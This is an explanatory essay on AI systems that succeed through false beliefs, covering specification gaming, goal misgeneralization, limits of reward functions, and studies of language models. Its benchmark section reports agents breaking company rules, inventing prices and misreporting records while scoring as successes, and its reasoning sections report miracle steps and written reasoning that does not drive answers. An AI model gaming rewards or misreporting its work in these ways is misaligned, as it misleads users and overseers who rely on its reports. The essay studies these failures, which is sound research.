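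Even an agent with perfectly accurate transition probabilities can be wrong about what causes what. Suppose that whenever the robot steps on the plate, a lamp above the door turns green just as the lock opens. The robot's model may predict both events correctly but treat the lamp as the cause of the lock opening. This mistake would not stop the robot from achieving any goal in the building as it is, because the lamp and the lock always change together. It would matter if an electrician disconnected the lamp. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve new goals in the same environment without knowing how variables that change together affect each other. Richens and Tom Everitt had shown in 2024 that an agent does need this knowledge to adapt to a large enough set of changes in the environment.

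## Whether the way of succeeding can be stated as a target

An engineer who discovers that her courier robot has been delivering parcels using a false map may want to train it to succeed in the intended way. But she and the robot both have plans, so she has to decide whether "intended" refers to her plan or the robot's.

### Whose way

Both robots succeed through false beliefs. The robot with the useless button departs from its own plan, because the button does not open the door. The courier's departure is less obvious. It drives up the north corridor as it meant to, but it chose that corridor only because its map wrongly shows a locked gate in the south one.

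A second courier has a perfect map and the same reward as the first, but its designer did not think to mention the kitchen. The robot finds that the route through the kitchen is only 20 metres long, so it earns 8 points instead of 7 by driving between the cooks. Everything happens as the robot planned, and only the designer's plan has gone wrong. Researchers call this specification gaming. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the case in which the designer's specification has a flaw that she did not foresee.

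Shah and colleagues contrast it with goal misgeneralization, in which the specification is correct but the agent still learns to pursue the wrong goal. In their main example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing some for each wrong one. During training, it learns to follow a partner that visits the spheres in the correct order. When they replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, steering skilfully round the obstacles while losing reward. They distinguish this from a loss of ability, which they saw when they turned the agent's view upside down and the agent got stuck in one place.

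A courier could go wrong in the same way if a porter walked from the lobby to the right room on every day of its training. It might learn to follow the porter, and would then follow him even when he was going somewhere else.

One could also say that the agent with the spheres had the right goal and a false belief, namely that its partner knew the order. Shah and colleagues attribute goals by behaviour alone, so an agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, even if nothing inside the agent represents that goal. The agent carried on even though it could observe its losses, which suggests that it was not simply mistaken, although an agent that has never needed to attend to its losses may not have learned to. Under either description, the agent succeeded while its partner knew the order and failed once the partner did not, so this is not a case of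 success through false belief.

The designer can also succeed through false belief. She wants deliveries and plans to get them by having the robot learn its way around the building. The robot with the false map makes the deliveries without having learned its way around. Some of the unease about such a robot may therefore concern her plan more than the robot's.

### Whether it is a fault of alignment

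AI alignment is, roughly, the work of building AI systems that do what people want. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposes a narrow definition, on which an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Under this definition, success through false belief is not an alignment failure. Christiano gave the same definition on the podcast AXRP (2021), where he called it "intent alignment".

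The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. In Christiano's example, an assistant goes to buy apples for his employer because he believes she likes them, but she prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned for trying to do what she wants, even though buying apples is not what she wants. An aligned assistant can also be wrong about the world. If the courier with the false map is trying to deliver its parcels as the operator wants, it is aligned, and correcting the map would make it a better courier without making it more aligned.

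Christiano draws the line there for practical reasons. He thinks a broader definition would be defensible but would include many problems that are less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. A robot that wants to keep the parcels and a robot that is wrong about a gate do seem to need different repairs. An assistant that is aligned under his definition could still do harm by mistake, and one of his examples is building an unaligned AI.

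The word "trying" causes difficulty because, as Christiano admits, it is unclear how to apply ideas like intention and motive to an AI system. He also warns against inferring an agent's motives from the objective that shaped it, since evolution optimised human beings for reproductive fitness but most people are not trying to maximise it. To call the courier aligned but mistaken, we must therefore already know what it is trying to do, and the agent with the spheres shows how hard it can be to tell a mistaken agent from one with a different goal. Success makes this even harder, because nobody investigates a parcel that arrives, whereas someone who wanted oranges will notice the apples.

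A broader definition could include the false map. In *AI alignment topics*, a description of research he wanted to fund, Christiano writes of systems that "robustly advance human interests". A success that depends on a mistake may not qualify, on a natural reading of "robustly". An operator needs to know what a robot will do next, and its past deliveries are evidence of that only if whatever produced them will keep working. Shah and colleagues point out that two versions of a network can do equally well in training and very differently afterwards, as the couriers with the true and false maps did once the north corridor closed.

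But on this second view, alignment depends on things that have little to do with the robot's goals. Any gap in an agent's knowledge could make it fail somewhere, so every agent would be misaligned to some degree, and the courier could become misaligned overnight because a builder closed a corridor. The view also groups together failures of very different severity. The agent that followed the bad partner scored well below zero, whereas one that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The courier's false belief merely leaves it idle. But false beliefs don't always leave a robot idle, since a capable robot that mistook a stairwell for a lift would also act very competently on its mistake.

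The third view is that the manner of acting is part of what an aligned agent should value. Peli Grietzer argues for something like this in The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, with the formula "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician wants there to be more good mathematics, and she wants to bring it about by doing good mathematics. Scientists who spread the truth by fraud, threats and bribery would undermine the process that finds it. Grietzer treats honesty and kindness as similar practices, except that they apply to whatever one does.

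He also sketches a rule for choosing between actions. The agent adds two numbers. The first increases with how well the present action exhibits the quality in question, up to a limit. The second increases with how well the agent expects its later actions to exhibit it, up to a lower limit. Suppose that the quality is carefulness, the limits are 10 and 4, and the courier could attend a mapping session that would make its later trips more careful:

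| Option | Carefulness now | Carefulness later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the session and drive slowly | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Drive slightly faster to reach the session | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Race through a crowd to reach the session | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The courier goes to the session but does not race there. Without the limits, a long enough period of care later could outweigh any amount of recklessness now.

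The essay suggests why false beliefs might matter even when nothing goes wrong, although they are not its subject. A mathematician who reaches a true theorem by an invalid argument has the result she wanted but has not done good mathematics, because the argument was most of the point, whereas the route is usually not the main point of delivering a parcel. The third view can therefore explain why the same kind of success seems serious in one activity and trivial in another. It applies to the courier only indirectly, since a careful robot can still have a false map and a careless one can have a true map by luck.

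Grietzer acknowledges that it is hard to say where a practice ends. Picking up a pen may be part of doing mathematics, but he is less sure about taking the bus to the office, and he needs some reason why an AI mathematician should not regard harvesting the Earth for computing power as preparation. His answer is that qualities like kindness and respect have to govern everything that supports a practice. *Aligning to Virtues*, which also favours training AI systems towards virtues, notes that virtues leave a system more leeway in how it decides, so it is harder to tell whether the training worked. The post replies that this will be increasingly true of AI systems anyway. That is a good reason to prepare for the problem, but it does little to justify choosing a target that adds to it.

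Christiano's classification seems right for the courier, because nothing is wrong with what the robot is trying to do. But this settles only what to call the fault, and the engineer may still want to train the robot out of it.

### Four targets for the courier

She could aim at any of four things, keeping the charge for distance in each case:

1. **The end state alone.** The parcel is in the right room.
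2. **An allowed set of routes.** The parcel is in the right room, and the robot used the north or the south corridor.
3. **Success plus accurate belief.** The parcel is in the right room, and the robot's map is correct.
4. **Success across varied circumstances.** The parcel gets to the right room in many versions of the building.

She should also consider how each target would affect useful accidents. Suppose a courier is wrong about its position, takes a wrong turn, and discovers a disused 20-metre passage to the room.

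| Target | Has a false map | Cuts through the kitchen | Follows the porter | Finds the passage by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End state alone | Passes | Passes | Passes while he goes to the right room | Passes |
| Allowed routes | Passes | Fails | Passes while he also keeps to the corridors | Fails |
| Success plus accurate belief | Fails | Passes | Passes if its map is correct | Fails on that trip |
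| Varied circumstances | Fails if a change exposes the error | Passes | Fails if he sometimes goes elsewhere | Passes |

The end state is easy to check, and rewarding it leaves the robot free to discover new ways of reaching it. But the reward doesn't correct the errors in the robot's map, and the cooks will complain.

A list of allowed routes is a simple process reward, and it keeps the robot out of the kitchen. It has no effect on the robot with the false map, which uses a permitted corridor for a bad reason. It also rules out the passage, which would have been worth 8 points per delivery instead of 7. The kitchen and the passage are equally long, and the engineer hadn't thought of either when she wrote the list, though she would object to the kitchen and welcome the passage. She could review each new route after the robot takes it, as criminal courts can judge an unexpected route after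 the event, but only if the robot sometimes leaves the permitted ones.

The third target is a belief-dependent reward, meaning that the score depends on what the robot believes as well as on what it does. As an illustration, the engineer could take off *w* points for each false entry on the map whenever the robot makes a delivery:

reward = 10 − (metres travelled ÷ 10) − *w* × (number of false entries)

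The courier's map has two false entries, the length of the north corridor and the gate. These are the rewards if training corrects one error, both or neither:

| Errors left on the map | Corridor it takes | No penalty | *w* = 1 | *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and gate | North | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Gate only | North | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Length only | South | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| None | North | 7 | 7 | 7 |

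Removing the gate first makes the robot worse at its job, because the south corridor then looks shorter than the north one. With a penalty of 1, the robot would lose a point for correcting an error, and training might put the gate back. The penalty has to be more than 2 for every correction to raise the reward. But if it is more than 3.5, a delivery with both errors gets a negative reward, and the robot learns to wait in the lobby instead.

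The engineer also has to be able to read the map. If the courier has a separate map, she can open a file. In an ordinary network she would need a probe or the agent's own reports, and training on these might change what they show without changing what the agent relies on. Even if she could confirm that the map was correct, this would not show that the robot has knowledge, since a map can be right by luck. The target would also penalise useful false beliefs. An R-MAX courier would lose points from the first day for the optimism that makes it explore. The robot that found the passage would lose points on the trip when it did so, although it could earn 8 on every trip after it had corrected its map.

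The fourth target changes the building instead of the map. Shah and colleagues give some evidence that variety in training helps. They trained agents in a simple game to collect apples while being chased by monsters, which the agents could destroy by picking up shields. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around. In a test of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the game without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on episodes of 200. Variety corrected the agent's goal in this case, and it could correct a false belief in the same way if acting on the belief led to worse results in the new circumstances.

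The result then depends on which circumstances the engineer includes. Suppose she tests the two couriers in the original building, during the repairs to the north corridor, and with that corridor closed. The robot with the correct map averages 5.7 points and the one with the false map 3.7. If she adds the building with a real gate in the south corridor, the first robot's average falls to 1.75, below the 2.75 of the robot with the imaginary gate on its map. Varied training favours whatever map suits the chosen buildings. It also cannot correct an error that makes no difference in any of them, such as the swapped lifts when both rooms are worth the same.

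### What a reward function can express

To train the robot, the engineer has to translate the target from words into numbers. Reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend on the current state of the environment, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. Some tasks cannot be expressed with rewards of this kind.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). It proves that each definition includes tasks that no Markov reward can express in some environments. In one example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

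A version for the courier needs only two pillars in a hall. The robot can pass each one on the left or the right, and both sides lead to the same spot. To spread the wear on the carpet, the designer wants it to pass one pillar on the left and the other on the right, in either order. Let L1 and R1 be the rewards for passing the first pillar on the left and on the right, and L2 and R2 the same for the second. If both acceptable policies are to be best, then

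L1 + R2 = R1 + L2 = the highest total

The unacceptable policies earn L1 + L2 and R1 + R2. These two totals add up to twice the highest total, so they cannot both be lower than it. Letting one acceptable policy earn more than the other doesn't help, because the unacceptable pair still averages the same as the acceptable pair.

This result concerns the second target, the allowed set of routes. The engineer can still keep the robot out of the kitchen by setting a large penalty for entering it. The problem arises when what is acceptable at one point depends on what the robot did earlier. If the robot's state recorded which side of the first pillar it had passed, the engineer could reward passing the second on the opposite side. Abel and colleagues assume a finite environment and deterministic policies, and do not consider how rewards affect the course of learning. They also provide an efficient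 algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward function, so the problem is not confined to contrived examples.

Another of their examples, which bears more directly on false beliefs, is that no Markov reward can favour one policy over another if the two differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. The courier with the true map and the courier with the false map differ only in this way in the original building, because the north corridor never closes there. A reward for the end state or for the route therefore gives them the same score. This limit affects the first two targets, and the fourth avoids it by closing the corridor.

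The fourth target has its own limit. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show this for tasks that depend on what could have happened, which they call modal tasks. One of their examples is the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to where it started, whether or not it does.

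Suppose a robot earns 1 point for a delivery to the archive and loses 2 for entering a place with no way out. The archive door locks behind the robot in one building but not in another. A robot that makes the delivery and stays in the archive should score −1 in the first building and 1 in the second, compared with 0 for staying in the lobby. But the same events occur in both buildings, so an ordinary reward function gives both trips the same score, which is wrong for one of them.

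Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward function can express any modal task in a single known environment. They also show that no single function works in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible. For the archive, the designer would have to list the places with no way out in each building. Skalse and Abate consider this contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to set tasks for environments the designer doesn't know in detail.

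Robustness also depends on what could have happened, so the theorem limits an engineer who wants to score a single delivery by how it would have gone in other buildings. She can still train the robot in many buildings with the ordinary reward for deliveries, and learn about the other cases by running them.

She might, however, want a robot that does tolerably well everywhere, even if its average is lower. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would prefer the first. Economists represent such caution by transforming the total reward so that each extra point counts for less than the one before. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward generally cannot capture this caution. The transformation keeps trajectories in the same order, but two Markov rewards that rank all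 conceivable trajectories in the same order must give totals that differ only in scale and starting point, if at all. The proof assumes that the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, is at least 0.5. There can be exceptions in environments where many of those trajectories cannot occur.

They also prove a result that affects the third target, because success and accurate belief are two objectives. A single Markov reward can combine several objectives only by a weighted sum, as the penalty *w* did for the courier. This excludes a rule that the engineer might well prefer, which is to get as many deliveries as possible provided that accuracy reaches some threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 0.9, and that she can already turn accuracy into a reward:

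| Robot | Accuracy | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 9 |
| B | 0.9 | 5 |
| C | 1.0 | 3 |

Robot B should come first, since A is below the threshold and C delivers less. With a weight of *w* on accuracy, B beats A only if 5 + 0.9*w* is more than 9 + 0.8*w*, which requires *w* to be above 40. B beats C only if 5 + 0.9*w* is more than 3 + *w*, which requires *w* to be below 20, so no weight puts B first. This limit applies to a single reward function but not to training in general, because specialised algorithms can keep the two objectives separate and enforce a threshold.

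These results would be less of a problem if a task were a single policy. Skalse and Abate note that for any deterministic policy that ignores the past, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. The designer could reward the robot whenever it did what that policy would do. But a designer who could write down the right action for every place would have little need to train the robot. Skalse and Abate prefer to treat a task as a ranking of policies, because training seldom finds the optimal policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

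In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared Markov rewards with 16 other ways of stating an objective. They argued that none can both express every objective the others can and be easily optimised with current techniques. They considered finite environments and agents that respond only to the present state, but they report that many, though not all, of their results also hold for agents that take the past into account.

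Two of these alternatives help with allowed routes. A reward machine gives the reward function a small memory, which is enough to solve the problem of the pillars. Linear temporal logic can state conditions such as "never enter the kitchen" and "eventually reach the room". But a formula in this logic is either true or false of a trip, so in a building where nothing happens by chance, the designer could not use it to rank three routes, with the passage first, the north corridor second and the south corridor third.

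A third alternative suits the fourth target, if the engineer only wants the robot to succeed often enough. She can calculate the expected reward first and then apply a cut-off, so that all policies that deliver at least half the time count as equally good. Subramani and colleagues prove that no method of scoring individual trips can express this, even one based on the whole trip. If a delivery scores more than a failure, a policy that delivers more often always scores higher.

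The third target raises a problem that none of the 17 addresses. They all rank policies, and a policy specifies only what the agent does, so two robots with the same policy but different beliefs get the same rank. Abel and colleagues leave to later work the question of whether reward can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

One way around this is to treat the robot's map as part of the environment's state. A Markov reward can then depend on the map as it does on anything else in the building. But this would reward agreement between the map and the building, which the robot could bring about either by erasing the gate from its map or by getting someone to lock the south corridor.

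## Measuring and rewarding sound reasoning in language models

A language model usually has no separate record of its beliefs that an engineer could open and check. But it writes a lot of text while working towards a result, including messages to users, requests to other programs and the steps of a calculation. Researchers have used this text to judge how a model succeeded, and some have turned their judgements into training rewards. A mistake in the text is easier to find than a false belief, but the mistake may not come from a false belief.

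### Customer-service agents that break the rules and pass

τ-bench tests language models as customer-service agents for an airline or an online shop. The model gets the company's rules, along with tools for looking up and changing its records, and a second model plays the customer. A run usually counts as a success if the company's database ends up in the expected state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on the benchmark and then examined how each success had come about. Under their stricter standard, a success counts only if it passes six gates:

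1. **Policy compliance.** The agent did nothing that the rules forbid.
2. **Policy faithfulness.** It described the rules correctly.
3. **Execution consistency.** It did what it claimed to have done.
4. **Data faithfulness.** It reported the company's records correctly.
5. **Intent adherence.** It respected the customer's stated wishes.
6. **Question fulfilment.** It answered every direct question or explained why it could not.

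They call a success that fails any of these gates corrupt. Many did:

| | Success rate | Success rate with the gates | Share of successes that fail a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

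*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) summarises this as violations in 27 to 78 per cent of successes. That matches the original, but the range reflects differences between models, not uncertainty about a single rate. The gates also change the ranking. In the shop, Mistral beats Kimi without them but loses to it with them. The models also tend to make different errors. In the airline runs, GPT-5 most often broke a rule, Kimi most often misstated one, and Mistral most often got the data wrong, sometimes by inventing prices or flights.

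GPT-5 judged whether each run, including its own, passed the gates. Cao and colleagues then read all 131 successful airline runs that it had flagged and confirmed violations in about 95 per cent of them. Because they read only flagged runs, this check does not show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

Advani's results give some reason to worry about that. Advani tested whether five models could detect runs in which an agent claimed to have finished a task but the database showed that it had not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83. The models tended to accept claims of success from agents that signed off confidently. This task was different from checking the six gates, so the low scores may not carry over.

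A violation does not have to involve a false belief. In one run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her record, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member. The benchmark gave it full marks because it had looked her up and left the database unchanged. GPT-5 may have believed the customer over the record, or it may just have repeated her claim.

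In another run, Kimi tried to send a refund to a certificate the customer had chosen, got an error, and used his gift card without asking him. Kimi had probably believed, wrongly, that the certificate would work, but it broke the rule about consent only after the error message had corrected that belief.

A third case looks more like success through false belief. A customer wanted to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. Kimi opened three of his five bookings and settled on the third, a trip from Newark to Orlando. It found that the trip's first flight had already landed, and transferred the customer to a human with a note that described the booking as Philadelphia to LaGuardia. The correct booking did not qualify for cancellation either, so the database stayed unchanged, as the benchmark required, and Kimi got full marks. Like the agent in Lumer's example who mistakes one person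 for another, Kimi seems to have mistaken one booking for another. If the booking it chose had qualified, Kimi might have cancelled the wrong trip.

However, the only clear success here is the benchmark's. The customer still had his flight, and it is hard to say what Kimi was trying to achieve. Some other successes came from a fault in the simulated customer, which sometimes agreed to a proposal and ended the conversation in the same message, leaving the agent no turn in which to act:

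| What the agent had agreed to do | What would have happened without the fault | Benchmark's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral promised to cancel a ticket that the rules did not allow it to cancel | A forbidden cancellation | Full marks |
| Mistral promised three passengers an upgrade, quoting the price for one passenger ($1,197) as the total | An upgrade costing far more than the customer had agreed to | Full marks |
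| GPT-5 refused to cancel or change a similar ticket, and offered a new booking for $186 | A legitimate booking, which would have scored zero | Full marks |

In the first two cases, the agent failed to do what it had promised, and the benchmark rewarded it for the failure. In the third, the benchmark would have penalised GPT-5 for helping the customer, because the expected result allowed no change to the database. None of these is a success through false belief like Susie's, because the agent did not get the result it was working towards.

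### Right answers from bad arguments

In mathematics the goal is clearer, and a reader can check each step. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward for correct final answers only. Four annotators then looked for unsound solutions among those with correct answers, and found six kinds of fault:

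| Fault | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising from a few cases | Checks a rule for 1, 2 and 3, then asserts it for every number | 21 |
| An error that does not affect the answer | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of *x* | 15 |
| An unchecked precondition | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero | 34 |
| An unproved assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the relevant case | 18 |
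| A numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| A miracle step | Writes the right answer after muddled working that does not lead to it | 21 |

Cancelling the sixes comes closest to success through false belief. If the model really relies on a rule that matching digits can be cancelled, it reaches the right answer by a false rule. The rule also works for 26/65, but it turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. Failing to check a precondition is different, because someone who forgets to consider whether *x* is zero may not believe anything false about it.

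Miracle steps may also occur because the model can sometimes produce the correct answer without working it out. Mang and colleagues made the model answer immediately, with no working, and kept its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33 to 73 per cent of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83 per cent for problems on which the model had produced miracle steps, and 63 per cent for those on which its solutions had the other faults. In one of the benchmarks, the AIME competition, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the correct one only 6.4 per cent of the time.

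Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers before the reward training, though they admit their evidence is only correlational. If they are right, a model that writes a miracle step is more like a pupil who has seen the answer sheet than one who has misunderstood the method. Such a pupil has a true belief about the answer and adds the working only to make it look as if they had worked it out.

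Larger models made such errors too. The test used 32 questions on which all of the small model's correct answers had come from unsound solutions. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, 4 with unsound solutions, and OpenAI's o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 with unsound solutions. These questions were unusually prone to the problem, so the figures are not general error rates.

A common way to score a model in mathematics is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts has the right answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires at least one attempt with both a right answer and sound reasoning. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.) If *D* of *G* attempts meet both conditions, then

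CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (ways to choose *K* of the other *G* − *D* attempts) ÷ (ways to choose *K* of all *G* attempts)

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Four have the right answer, but only one of those has sound reasoning. With *K* = 2, Pass@K is 1 − 6/28, or 0.79, and CoT-Pass@K is 1 − 21/28, or 0.25.

Wen and colleagues applied the measure to a dispute about whether reward training teaches models to reason. Other researchers had found that an untrained model often catches up with a trained one if both get enough attempts, which suggested that training only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues found the same with Pass@K, but on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the trained model kept its lead in CoT-Pass@K through 1,024 attempts. Many of the untrained model's late successes must therefore have had flawed reasoning. The lead was less clear on easier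 problems, and there was none on a set that included many physics questions.

The checker was another language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It checked each solution several times, and the trained model still scored well when a solution had to pass every check. Repeating the check helps with random errors, but not when the checker consistently accepts a bad argument.

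### What outcome reward does to the argument

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. In the kind of training they consider, the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem. Each scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the update depends on its advantage:

advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

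Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Let *p* be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, let α be the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and let β be the same chance for unsound reasoning. In a large enough group, with standard deviation σ, the averages are

sound reasoning: (1 − *p*)(α − β) ÷ σ

unsound reasoning: −*p*(α − β) ÷ σ

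As long as α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training favours sound reasoning on average even though the reward does not depend on it.

The theorem treats all unsound reasoning as one category, however, and some shortcuts succeed much more often than others. Suppose that a model solves a problem in three ways:

| Kind of solution | Share of attempts | Right answers | Average advantage |
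|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | 30% | 90% | +1.00 |
| Muddled working, then a jump to a remembered answer | 10% | 95% | +1.10 |
| Muddled working without the jump | 60% | 7.5% | −0.68 |

Unsound solutions give the right answer 20 per cent of the time overall, so α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and the theorem's assumption holds. Yet training reinforces the jump slightly more strongly than the sound argument. Every right answer gets the same advantage, about +1.20, however the model found it. Outcome reward can therefore leave one kind of unsound solution in place even while most others become rarer.

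Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about α and β can fail, and that training would then reinforce bad reasoning. When they repeated an earlier training run, the share of sound reasoning among right answers rose throughout. But after 180 steps, when the model was getting most of the easier training questions right almost every time, a substantial fraction of its solutions still had flaws.

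Even a sound argument may have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two properties of written reasoning:

- **Causal importance.** They cut the reasoning off at successive points and made the model answer from there. If the answer it would eventually have given was already as likely near the beginning as at the end, the measure is close to zero.
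- **Sufficiency.** They removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times.

They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of task, mostly puzzles and small calculations, rewarding it only for its answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points.

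They also trained models to answer the same tasks directly, without reasoning first. On tasks where causal importance and sufficiency both ended up very low, the models that answered directly did 5 points better on average. Where at least one ended up higher, the models that reasoned did better by 18 points. So the written reasoning seems to have contributed little or nothing to success on the first group of tasks.

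Yu and colleagues' result does not contradict Wen and colleagues', because reasoning can become sounder without becoming the cause of the answer. Wen and colleagues also used a model about ten times larger, and problems that were harder to solve without step-by-step reasoning. Yu and colleagues found that the causal importance of reasoning fell on fewer than half of the tasks. This shows that outcome reward doesn't guarantee reasoning that affects the answer, but not that it usually weakens the effect.

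### Rewarding the reasoning as well

Mang and colleagues tried to train out the faults they had found. They had Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro write a marking scheme, or rubric, for each problem, and trained a small model to mark solutions out of ten by it. They then used these marks as the reward in place of the right-answer score. Here are the results on the AIME problems from 2024, with 1,024 attempts at each:

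| Share of problems with at least one | Reward for right answers | Reward by rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Right answer with sound reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |

Across the test problems, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and unchecked preconditions from 232 to 113. But errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this rise to longer solutions, which give the model more chances to make mistakes, and don't consider it a step backwards. They may be right if the goal is to prepare for an exam. The rise is less reassuring for the question of false belief, because a solution that derives |*x*| from the wrong value of *x* relies on something false, whereas a jump to a remembered answer doesn't have to.

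Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the examples that trained the small marker, and judged the final results. Human checks found that Gemini agreed well with experts and did not favour the new model. The reward was less reliable. Gemini judged that 17.6 per cent of the right answers that got ten out of ten from the small marker had unsound reasoning.

A process reward can also score steps one at a time. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on school arithmetic problems. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for writing too many:

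| Reward | Right answers (1,319 questions) | Solutions with valid reasoning (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Answers only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| Steps 90%, answers 10% | 61.1% | 60% |
| Steps 50%, answers 50% | 57.4% | Not reported |
| Steps 10%, answers 90% | 49.3% | Not reported |

Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that the steps-only reward led to more valid steps, but in their results it produced the most right answers and the fewest valid solutions. They found that the model often repeated steps or strayed from the right calculation before returning to it, which makes sense if each matching step earns credit regardless of what surrounds it.

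The mixture of 90 per cent steps and 10 per cent answers looks best overall, but in valid reasoning it beats the untrained model by only about two questions out of 45. The gap between 63.7 and 53.8 per cent is large enough to take seriously, but it is in right answers rather than valid reasoning. Palandye and colleagues also ran each kind of training only once, so that gap might shrink or grow in another run.

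One can also train a model on examples of good reasoning before rewarding it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues chose eight tasks where causal importance had ended up near zero, and first trained the model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning on them. With 64 examples, causal importance after the reward training was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without examples. Accuracy also improved, from about 0.3 without examples to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets of examples.

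They also tried adding a bonus for causal importance or sufficiency to the reward for right answers. Each bonus raised both measures without lowering accuracy. A second team tested these bonuses on unfamiliar tasks and got less encouraging results. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that cutting off a model's reasoning removes information as well as testing whether the model uses it, so a reward based on cutting can teach the model to write less informative reasoning.

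Their alternative is to shuffle the lines of the reasoning and leave their content alone. If the answer depends on the argument, they reason, it should become less likely when the steps are out of order:

CRoS score = log-probability of the answer after the original reasoning − average log-probability after shuffled versions

Among solutions with the right answer, those with a higher score get a higher reward. The team trained a model with 4 billion parameters on two kinds of puzzle, and then tested it on new examples of those puzzles and on five unfamiliar kinds:

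| Training | Familiar puzzles | Unfamiliar puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 37.0% |
| Reward for right answers | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| The same, plus causal importance | 32.5% | 34.2% |
| The same, plus sufficiency | 31.0% | 43.8% |
| The same, plus CRoS | 34.5% | 46.8% |

On the unfamiliar puzzles, the causal-importance bonus left the model worse than before training. On familiar ones it lowered the score by only two points, which fits fairly well with the first team's finding that accuracy did not suffer. CRoS led sufficiency by 15 problems out of 500. It also did better on Wen and colleagues' measure of right answers with sound reasoning, averaging 43.4 per cent over different numbers of attempts, against 41.4 per cent for the best alternative.

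The team then added hints to questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. After CRoS training, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 34.0 per cent of these cases, compared with 20.2 per cent for the best alternative. Even so, in about two thirds of these cases the reasoning left out something that had affected the answer.

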